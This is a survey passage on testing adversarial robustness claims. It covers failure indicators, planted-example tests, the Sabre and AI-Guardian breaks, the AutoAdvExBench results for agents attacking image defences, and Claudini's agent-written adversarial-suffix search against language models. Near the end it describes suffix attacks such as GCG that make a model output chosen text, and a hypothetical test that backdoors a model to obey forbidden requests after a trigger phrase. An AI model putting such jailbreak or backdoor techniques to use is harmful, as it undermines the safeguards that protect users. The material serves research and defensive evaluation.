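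*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool with almost the same name as Yao and colleagues' tool, but it adapts in a narrower way, keeping the attack fixed and changing its starting points. After a first round, it records which starting directions led to successes and favours similar ones. It also gradually drops images whose loss stays low and spends the time on more promising ones. On nearly 50 models, it lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.1 points more than AutoAttack, but needed about a tenth as many forward runs of the model.

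Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used automatic search to build better fixed sets of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their search starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that brings the most improvement per extra iteration. They ran the finished sets, without further tuning, on 45 leading RobustBench defences. For 29 of these, the measured robustness was below the lowest figure previously known. *A³D* (2022) also searches for attacks that are both strong and fast.

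None of these tools has replaced AutoAttack as the usual test, and researchers' reasons for using it suggest why. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) attributes its popularity to its low computational demands, its lack of settings to tune, and results that do not depend on the user. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also mentions its fixed settings, along with its variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks. Searching for an attack to fit each defence gives up the fixed settings and takes more computation. It also gains little on the models that RobustBench accepts, because the leaderboard's rules exclude many of the randomised and non-differentiable defences on which searching helps.

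Automated search did not replace experts on unusual defences either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that, for most defences, the best way to run a strong adaptive attack was still for a person to code it.

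## Tests that check whether the attack itself was strong enough

When an attack fails, the defence may be robust or the attack may be weak, and using a stronger standard attack does not show which. The journal version of *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) reports a randomised ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy on small colour images under the full AutoAttack. An adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 18.2%, so AutoAttack is not always effective against defences of this kind.

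Researchers have built two kinds of test for the attack itself. One looks for known types of failure in how the attack ran. The other hides an adversarial example in the defended model and checks whether the attack finds it. Both help a reader judge whether a failed attack is evidence that the defence works, though neither test breaks a defence itself.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues set out to automate checks that the 2019 guidelines leave to the evaluator. They thought evaluators had mostly neglected the guidelines because applying them is hard. Each of their six indicators detects one cause of attack failure and points to a fix.

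| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient at the input is zero or computing it causes an error | use BPDA for the step that causes the problem |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | average over the randomness or over nearby points |
| Silent success | the attack finds an adversarial example, moves on and returns a point that isn't one | return the best point found |
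| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the attack's total progress came in its last ten steps | take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the result fools the stand-in model that the evaluator attacked but not the real defence | use a loss and a stand-in that cover the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | use a different loss |

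To measure instability, the tool draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the input. If $L_0$ is the loss at the input and $L_1, \dots, L_{100}$ are the losses at those points, the score is

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The rounded model from the first section rounds away such small changes, so $V$ is zero and this indicator does not fire. But the gradient is also zero, so the unavailable-gradients indicator fires and points to BPDA, which is the right fix.

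To check whether an attack has finished, the tool records the best loss found so far at each step. Pintor and colleagues write the loss so that the attack tries to lower it. If $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ is the best loss after step $i$ and the attack takes $n$ steps, the share of progress made in the last ten is

$$D(x) = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

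Suppose the best loss falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps and is 1.2 after step 90. Then $D$ is 0.2/4, or 5%, and the attack probably needed more steps. An attack that never changes the input also shows no improvement in its last steps, so this indicator can't detect that failure. The evaluator therefore has to check for missing gradients first.

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe silent success as a general problem. They found it in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries: CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox and Torchattacks. All four returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model, and this flaw affected every evaluation that relied on that code.

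An unconstrained attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it fails, the fault is in the attack's search.

An evaluator first computes the gradient and stability indicators on ten inputs, because a full attack would be wasted if either one fires. After the full attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, then repeat the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no indicator fires, the evaluator tries the unconstrained attack on ten inputs. Software can do all of this diagnosis and some of the repairs, but Pintor and colleagues say that finding a better loss, the fix for the last two indicators in the table, is hard to automate.

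### Before and after the fixes

Pintor and colleagues recreated the original evaluations of seven image defences, using 100 images for each. They also ran APGD with each of its two losses. The table gives robust accuracy on handwritten digits in the first row and on small colour images in the others.

| Defence | Indicators that fired on the original evaluation | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
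|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
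| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The indicators flagged no problems in two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound. In one, PGD reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, and in the other, a network trained on adversarial examples kept 48% accuracy.

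The original attack on k-Winners Take All found adversarial examples for 23% of the images, but then kept searching and returned points that did not fool the model. After the fixes, the model's accuracy under attack was 9%, still well above what Tramèr and colleagues had reached by averaging over ten times as many random points. Two indicators still fired, correctly signalling that the attack could be improved.

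Six of the seven evaluations were already known to be flawed, and Pintor and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at these same models. The results therefore show that the indicators detect familiar mistakes, but are weaker evidence that they detect new ones. Deep Neural Rejection is better evidence, because nobody had broken it before. Four of the seven researchers who developed the indicators had helped to design it.

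Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six newer models, and the unconstrained attack failed on some images for each. They called all six evaluations unreliable but did not build better attacks to confirm it. They were probably right about confidence-calibrated training, where the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images, because the search tool of Yao and colleagues found many adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. The other five models are networks trained on adversarial examples, and the unconstrained attack failed on between two and five of the ten images. Later attacks have seldom lowered AutoAttack's results for such networks by much. An attack can get stuck far from the original image without missing any adversarial examples inside a small bound, so some of these warnings may be false.

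Outside images, Pintor and colleagues tested three ordinary models that had no added defence:

- MalConv, which detects Windows malware, still caught 26% of 100 malicious programs after an attack that alters a program's file structure but keeps it working. Three indicators fired, including silent success on 12% of the programs. Returning the best point found would therefore lower the figure to about 14%. Pintor and colleagues also recommend BPDA, but they do not report the accuracy after either fix.
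- Drebin, which detects Android malware, kept 58% accuracy when the attacker could add five objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25. No indicator fired, as expected, because the model is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere.
- A network that recognises four spoken words fell from 99% accuracy to 0%, again with no indicator firing.

The method therefore runs on other kinds of data, but these cases do not show that it corrects inflated claims there.

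### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators detect known failures in gradient attacks, so an attack can fail for an unfamiliar reason without triggering any of them. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on knowing why an attack fails and also works for attacks without gradients. They compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by finding a faulty step, without proving the opposite. Similarly, showing that the attack used to test a defence was weak should be enough to reject a robustness claim, and it takes less work than breaking the defence.

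The test creates a slightly modified model that is certain to have an adversarial example. For each test image, it does the following:

1. It draws 999 random points around the image, within 95% of the allowed change, and one more point at a corner of the allowed region.
2. It runs the image and all the points through the defended network up to the last layer and records that layer's inputs, known as features.
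3. It trains a new output layer with two classes, which must put the corner point in one class and the image and all 999 inner points in the other.
4. It runs the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the image.

The corner point is within the bound and belongs to a different class from the image, so it is an adversarial example. Everything before the last layer is unchanged, including whatever might spoil the gradient. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original model's, because unusually large or small scores can make some attacks fail.

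The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, whether the planted one or another. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images per defence and set the pass mark at 0.95. The test skips an image if no output layer can separate the points perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues report that this happened for only a few images, all with Mixup Inference, which is randomised.

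The rounded three-coordinate model shows why the test's result is easier to interpret than an ordinary failed attack. Suppose the features are the rounded coordinates, the inner points lie within 0.04 of $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the planted point is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$. All the inner points round to $x$, so a new output layer can easily separate them from the planted point. PGD still has a zero gradient and never leaves $x$, but this time an adversarial example certainly exists, so the attack must be at fault. If the inner points were up to 0.095 away, some would round to the planted point and the test would have to skip this input. Such a collision is extremely unlikely on an image with 3,072 values.

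Defences that include a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted point. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector was tuned for a different task and may reject very little. The inverted version therefore plants a point that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a rejected input. An attack has to take the detector into account to pass both versions.

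### How hard the planted example should be

Any attack passes the test if the planted example is too easy to find, and even a good attack fails if it is much harder to find than the defence's real adversarial examples. The evaluator can make the test harder by training with more inner points, or easier by planting more corner points. The evaluator can also move the new layer's decision boundary closer to the planted point, which shrinks the region where adversarial examples lie.

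Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this last setting with three attacks on one defence. The defence's robust accuracy had been 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. Moving the boundary closer to the planted point made the test harder and distinguished FAB, the strongest attack, from the other two. PGD and APGD found fewer adversarial examples as the boundary got closer, while FAB still found one every time.

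They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that rate fails the test. The evaluator also tries random points, half of them at corners of the allowed region, to check that the final version is not trivial. If this random search does nearly as well as the attack, a pass is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

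### Eleven of thirteen evaluations flagged

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. For eleven of the thirteen, the original evaluation scored below 0.95. Other researchers had already broken nine of these, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two came from Sarkar and colleagues, who had reported 60.15% robust accuracy. Their attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the modified models. Following up on this result, Zimmermann and colleagues found a bug that let some of the network's internal statistics keep updating during the attack, which changed the model. After they froze the statistics and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

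The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, with a claimed robust accuracy of 99%. Its designers' attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack, which was also designed to copy the internal features of a normal image, scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack worked correctly, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the model was already wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The test could not reveal this because its two-class model is always right about the unaltered image. The other evaluation was of a defence by Zhang and Wang, where random search succeeded more than 75% of the time even on the hardest version of the test that Zimmermann and colleagues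 managed to build.

They also tested the stronger attacks that had broken the thirteen defences. Nine attacks passed and four failed. The adversarial examples those four found are still valid, but a better attack might find more. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the experiment does not show how often the test would wrongly fail a sound one.

### Why passing proves less than failing

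An attack that fails the test has missed adversarial examples known to exist in a model almost identical to the defended one. If real adversarial examples were as hard to find as the planted ones, the first attack on the defence by Sarkar and colleagues would have measured about 96% robust accuracy on a model with no robustness at all. Its result of 60.15% on the real defence is therefore not evidence of robustness. It isn't evidence of weakness either, because a robust model can also be badly evaluated.

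Passing shows only that the attack can find one kind of adversarial example, which may be easier to find than the real ones. The test also replaces the output layer, so it does not check for problems there. Sometimes the evaluator has to change the attack too. For example, AutoAttack's DLR loss uses the third-highest score, so it can't run on a model with two classes. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition, and they ask designers of unusual defences to build their own versions of the test. The test may be hard to adapt to some classifiers, such as those that score each class by how well it explains the image.

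The same caution applies to the indicators. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can find known types of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### Sabre: warning signs in the published results

Some flawed evaluations can be spotted without either tool. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to two warning signs in the published results for Sabre, a defence accepted at that security conference.

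The Sabre paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. As with Error Correcting Codes, this is impossible, because no model can score above about 10% at that bound. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Sabre's designers replied that the defence removes noise, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

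*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, a 2024 paper on the attack, traces the results to a bug in the evaluation code, which had applied BPDA to Sabre's preprocessing step. Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, so that the attack used the step's own gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers said their first code release had been incomplete and supplied a new version. It rounded pixel values, a step the paper did not describe. This time the evaluation lacked BPDA where it was needed, and adding it in one line broke the defence again. A third version, with changes to about 300 lines, failed when Carlini disabled a single line.

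A short program could have detected both warning signs by comparing each reported accuracy with the accuracy on unaltered images and with the highest value possible at that bound. An automated search that tried each preprocessing step with and without BPDA, and kept whichever version fooled the model more often, would probably have found the first two bugs.

Carlini describes a case similar to Sabre's, involving a defence from the previous year's conference. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when each pixel could change by 2.5, even though pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

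### Checks in recent papers

Some recent defence papers still rely on the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defence passes all five checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that more iterations and larger perturbations strengthen the attack, and that Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. These checks are easy to run, but Pintor and colleagues cite work by Popovic and colleagues showing that evaluators can follow such guidelines and still overestimate robustness.

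*DRIFT* (2025) comes closer to the indicators. It measures the size of the gradient and compares the slope the gradient predicts with the slope of the loss measured between two nearby points. The two slopes nearly agreed, and few gradients were very small or very large. The slopes would also agree on the rounded model, because both are zero, so only the check on the gradient's size would reveal the problem.

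These papers are too few to show how often evaluators use the newer tests. Several of the researchers behind the indicators have since turned to comparing attack code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine networks with the same computing budget. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks, across a range of allowed changes. On small colour images, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Readers can therefore tell little about an attack's strength from its name in a paper, whereas a planted example tests the code that the evaluator actually ran.

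The indicators and the planted-example test were designed for classifiers. A similar test for a language-model defence might involve training the defended model to obey forbidden requests that follow a certain phrase, then checking whether an attack finds that phrase or another that works. But an arbitrary phrase could be much harder to find than a real weakness, and the extra training might change the rest of the model's behaviour. If an attack failed this test, that would therefore be weaker evidence against it than failing the image version.

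## AutoAdvExBench: language-model agents against published image defences

Language models can write their own attack code, so they are not limited to a fixed list of parts as Yao and colleagues' search tool was. AutoAdvExBench measures how often language-model agents break published image defences without help. Two years earlier, one of its developers had tried a setup in which a person still made all the decisions.

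### AI-Guardian: GPT-4 as the programmer

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) describes breaking the AI-Guardian defence with attack code that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from his English instructions. AI-Guardian appeared at IEEE S&P 2023, the security conference that accepted Sabre a year later.

AI-Guardian combines a classifier $f$, which anyone may see, with a secret transformation $t$ that overwrites part of each image:

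$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M) \cdot Z$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for each pixel $t$ keeps and 0 for each pixel it overwrites, and $Z$ is the pattern it writes there. If $M$ is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the pattern has 0.9 in the second position, the input $(0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.9, 0.1)$. The designers trained $f$ to label ordinary images correctly but to give a shuffled label when the pattern is present, so it might label a 3 with the pattern as a 7. The defended model adds the pattern, runs $f$ and reverses the shuffle. The designers expected that an image made to fool $f$ alone would not fool the defended model.

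Their threat model let the attacker read $f$ and see the defended model's scores for any image, but kept the mask, the pattern and the shuffle secret. Carlini's attack recovers all three:

1. To find the mask, it queries the defended model with a black image and then with images in which a single pixel is lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores unchanged, $t$ must overwrite that pixel. A 28 by 28 image of a digit takes 785 queries.
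2. To find the shuffle, it looks for small changes to $f$'s input that turn one class into another. Training has already taught $f$ to turn 3s into 7s when an image changes in a certain way, so 7 is by far the easiest wrong answer to reach from a 3. The attack spends only ten gradient steps on each pair of classes and picks the easiest target for each.
3. To find the pattern, it runs gradient descent on a guess until a copy of the defence gives the same scores as the real one. This takes about 78 queries, and the attack can reuse those from the first stage.

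Each stage recovered its secret perfectly on 100 test models. An attacker who knows the secrets can compute gradients through the whole defence. On the designers' own digit models, with a bound of 0.25, the attack produced a wrong label of Carlini's choice 92% of the time and cut accuracy to 0%. He gives the defence's robustness as 8%, compared with a claimed 98%, and the 8% seems to be the share of images on which the attack failed to produce the chosen label. AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack works.

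Carlini came up with all the ideas. He picked AI-Guardian partly because its published results looked wrong. For example, one standard attack succeeded 20% of the time when each pixel could change by 0.75 but less than 10% of the time when it could change by 1.0. The designers had also not tried to extract the secrets by querying the model, although the 2019 guidelines call for evidence that nobody can do so. The transcript includes several false starts, which Carlini blames on his own instructions. At one point he asked for code to recover the pattern before realising that he needed the shuffle first, so the attack could not work even though GPT-4's code ran correctly.

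Carlini had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster by hand. He compared GPT-4 with four undergraduates he had advised on an earlier attack paper. GPT-4 needed no explanation of any common attack and wrote routine code in under a minute. But it responded to unclear instructions without clarifying questions, repeated mistakes he had already corrected, and had trouble with ideas that rarely appear in the literature. He noted that breaking AI-Guardian did not require new ideas.

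### From 612,495 papers to 51 working defences

In AutoAdvExBench, an agent working without human direction receives a defence and must return images that fool it. To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues started with nearly every preprint uploaded to arXiv over ten years and narrowed the collection in stages.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier picks those on adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
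| GPT-4o picks those that may describe a defence | 1,652 |
| People keep clear cases that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| People get the code to run | 46 |

The 46 papers correspond to 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one version. The team kept only a few of the dozens of variants of training on adversarial examples, since an attack on one would very probably work on the others.

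Fewer than a quarter of the 211 defences ran after a few hours of work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the team does not take them as a sign that the papers are wrong. Getting old code to run is part of an attacker's job, but the benchmark tests agents only on defences that people have already got running.

The team added 24 exercises from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote at Google in 2020. The exercises are also real defences, rewritten in short, readable code for students to break. The team compares them to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles security specialists practise on.

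For each defence, an agent can get the paper, the source code, a working version of the model to check its own code against, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much it may change them (8/255 for colour images and 0.3 for digits). It must return altered images within that limit, using any method and any amount of computation. Giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made it less successful, because it usually got stuck in the code before it could use the paper's description.

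An attack counts as a success if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the accuracy of every defence under attack, and use the success count only when they need a single number. The threshold is a poor match for what an evaluator wants to know, because an attack can disprove a defence's claim without meeting it. The benchmark's version of Reversal with natural supervision, one of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined, classifies 88.9% of unaltered images correctly, so a successful attack has to bring accuracy below 44.5%. Croce and colleagues disproved the defence's claim with an attack that reduced accuracy to 58.4%, which would count as a failure on this benchmark.

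For the same reason, an agent probably cannot reach 100%. The benchmark includes several networks trained on adversarial examples, and strong networks of this kind, such as the leading model on RobustBench, keep more than half of their accuracy under every known attack.

### An agent in four steps

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 broke no defences when they were given only the code and the paper and asked for an attack, even with eight attempts per defence. When the models could see the error messages and rewrite their code up to 30 times, they broke three defences between them. Agents built for general programming tasks did little better. Breaking a defence takes several steps in sequence, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result.

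The team therefore built an agent that works through four tasks. It can read and write files, run code and check whether it has finished a task.

1. Write a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns the model's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it gives a gradient.
3. Run a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
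4. Extend this to an iterated attack such as PGD.

On the three-coordinate model that rounds its inputs, the first task produces code whose gradient is zero, so the second task requires BPDA. A single step of 0.1 in each coordinate then fools the model. The fourth task is unnecessary for such a simple model, but attacks on most real defences require it.

The table shows how many of the 51 real defences four of the models got through at each step.

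| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Iterated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences, half of them at the first step, before attacking anything. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to rewrite as array operations. It also rejected some correct solutions for randomised defences because the outputs did not exactly match the original's.

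Nine more defences stopped the agent at the second step, nearly always because they contained an operation with no obvious differentiable version. Another nine stopped it at the third step because the gradient it had built was useless. In one case, it wrapped the whole non-differentiable part in a block and supplied the sum of the input pixels as the block's gradient, which pushes every pixel the same way. In the three-coordinate example, such a gradient would lower all the coordinates and give $(0.5, 0.1, 0.0)$, which scores 0.3 and is still classified as "yes".

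Only two defences got past the one-step attack and then withstood the iterated one. In these cases the gradients were misleading, and the agent never found the right fix. Judging whether a second step worked is partly subjective, so the middle rows are less exact than the last row.

Carlini and colleagues put the cost per defence at between $0.51, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $3.74, for o1. Working through all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, or 20 to 45 minutes each. Tramèr and colleagues had needed up to five days per defence, though they kept working on each one until they broke it.

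Models that reason at length before acting, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, did worse in this setup. Having o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work and give advice after every five actions also lowered the success rate. The team suspects that reasoning models need a differently designed agent, as other researchers had found on other tasks.

### Exercises and real code

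The conference version of the paper, published in July 2025, added Claude Opus 4 and an ensemble of several agents. The table gives the share of defences broken. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are from the March 2025 preprint, and the rest are from the conference version.

| Agent | Exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
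| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that real code is much harder to attack than exercises, and that a model's score on one set poorly predicts its score on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 score almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. This matters beyond image classifiers because evaluators often use capture-the-flag puzzles to judge whether a model could carry out real attacks.

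The exercises are rewritten versions of real defences, so breaking them takes much the same knowledge of attacks. An agent that breaks three quarters of them can evidently apply BPDA, averaging and a suitable loss when the code is short. In a research repository, the flaw may be buried among a thousand lines of unrelated code. Old software is a particular obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. GPT-4 had also made errors in 2023 when Carlini asked it to convert AI-Guardian's TensorFlow models to a newer library.

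Old libraries explain only part of the gap. Without those 16 defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would rise from 11 out of 51 to 11 out of 35, or 31%, still well below its 54% on the exercises. The choice of defences may explain some of the rest. A course on breaking defences presumably contains ones that students can break, while some of the 51 real defences are robust enough that no known attack could halve their accuracy. The gap therefore probably overstates how much messy code holds agents back. With only 24 exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 18 to 13 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also be partly luck.

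### Agents and experts on the same defences

Experts had already attacked several of the benchmark's defences. The next table compares the best result of any agent in the preprint with the experts' results, which come from Tramèr, Croce, Zhang and their colleagues. The implementations and test images may differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Best agent | Experts |
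|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised purification | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 49.1% | 36.4% | under 1% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Score-based purification | 85.3% | no reduction | 33.7% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

The agent nearly matched the experts on the first defence, but an evaluator who relied on agents would have been badly misled about the other four. In hindsight, simple changes could have partly fixed two of those failures: removing the last sigmoid from Error Correcting Codes, and replacing CrossMax with an average in "Ensemble everything everywhere". A program could have tried both changes if they were on a predefined list, whereas an agent has to come up with them itself. Attacking the detector in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" required a search along the line between two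 images, which is not a variant of PGD.

The design of the four-step agent may cause some of the failures, since it leads every model towards a differentiable function and a standard iterated attack. It has no step for working out why an attack failed, although the experts spent much of their time doing this. The same models might do better with a different design.

### Contamination by published attacks

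Some of the benchmark's defences have published breaks, and language models are trained on a large part of the internet. An agent might therefore succeed by reproducing an attack from its training data, a problem evaluators call contamination.

Previously published attacks could affect a large share of the successes. In the preprint, the agents between them broke 14 of the 51 real implementations. At least seven of those 14 were versions of defences that experts had already broken in print: three of Mixup Inference, two of Sabre, one of k-Winners Take All and one of self-supervised purification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1%, but Carlini had published a one-line fix for Sabre's evaluation the year before.

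Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for not worrying much about recall. The success rates were low, so any recall had not helped enough to solve the task. The success rate also did not rise significantly when they put the published attack paper into the model's context. Results on other defences support their view. Experts published detailed breaks of Error Correcting Codes and Turning a Weakness into a Strength in 2020, and the agents still failed on both.

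Both reasons depend on the models being weak. An agent that can write the code reliably would benefit much more from remembering which loss to use, so contamination becomes a greater concern as agents improve. The developers have also published logs of the agents' attempts online in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which readers can filter by model and outcome. The logs help readers check how an attack came about, but later models may learn from them. The developers respond that researchers keep publishing new defences, from which anyone can build a fresh set. Testing agents only on defences published after their training data ends would better measure what they can do unaided.

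### What a success counts for

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to treat an agent's success as a definitive break of the defence. They had many defences to set up, so they may have chosen poor settings or used simplified versions. Third parties wrote some of the implementations.

The adversarial images are still valid for the model that the agent attacked, but that model may differ from the one the defence's paper describes. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with this by asking the designers of each defence to confirm the attack results. Anyone using an agent to challenge a published claim would need to do the same, or at least run the designers' own trained model with the settings from their paper. This takes much less expertise than finding the attack, but the agent does not do it.

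An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence of robustness. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures happened before it had a working copy of the defended model, so they are not evidence about robustness either way. For the rest, Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test could show whether the agent's attack was too weak.

### Models released since

All these scores are for models released by mid-2025. Searches in October 2026 found no AutoAdvExBench results for any model newer than Opus 4, so the available results don't directly measure current agents.

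Newer agents are probably much better at the programming. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. Within two hours per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 of them into working attacks, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers at several universities built the test, but Anthropic ran both models, which are its own. To attack a browser or an operating system, an agent must work through large amounts of code that wasn't written for teaching, and the agents of 2025 failed most often on such code.

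Better programming would help with the 29 real defences for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not produce a differentiable function. It might help less with defences with misleading gradients, where the agent has to work out what is wrong and choose a different loss or search method. Agents have since shown some ability to devise their own attack methods, though *Claudini* (2026) tests this on language models, not image defences.

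## Claudini: agents that write new attack algorithms

The agents in AutoAdvExBench applied known attacks. *Claudini* gives agents working code and asks them to improve the attack algorithm. The study tests this on language models, where searching for an adversarial input works differently than it does for images.

### Attacks that search over text

PGD can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but it can't do the same to text, which a language model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). The attacks in the study search for a suffix, a short run of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output when added to the input. GCG, the best-known method, dates from 2023. It uses the gradient only to suggest replacements for single tokens, then runs the model on many of them and keeps the best. Other methods treat each position as a blend of many tokens, follow the gradient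 as PGD would, and gradually reduce each blend to one token. A few methods use no gradient.

All of them try to lower the same loss. If the target output is the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and the suffix is $x$, the average loss per token is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each target token after the ones before it. A loss of 1.70 means that the model gives a typical target token a probability of about 18%. At 0.12 the figure is about 89%.

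### The research loop

The researchers first rewrote 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 to run in one framework. Some had extra parts that help only with particular attacks, such as a second model that judges whether an answer is harmful. The researchers removed most of these to compare the methods purely as optimisers.

An agent receives the code of these methods and their scores. In each round it reads the earlier results, proposes a new method, writes it as a program, tests it on a graphics card and records what to try next. The same prompt then starts the next round. This approach is called autoresearch, after a project that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Every method gets the same suffix length and the same computing budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), so no method can score higher by running longer. At the end, the researchers test the new methods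 on targets that the agent never saw.

People still had a small part in the main run, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The agent worked on three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B), and the researchers moved it to the next one when progress stalled.

### Why the targets are random

In the main task, each target is ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the suffix has 15 tokens. Random targets are harmless, but the researchers chose them mainly because the task then measures the optimiser's performance and little else.

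A random target sequence has no meaning to exploit and no shorter description, so a method has to search well to lower the loss. If the target were an ordinary sentence, a method could score well by finding words that make the sentence likely, such as a question it answers, and might then fail on the next target. The task is known to be possible, because an instruction to repeat the target would fit into a longer suffix, but none of the methods found such an instruction.

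A low score here does not mean a method is weak in general, because the published method may depend on parts that the researchers removed.

### Comparison with classical tuning

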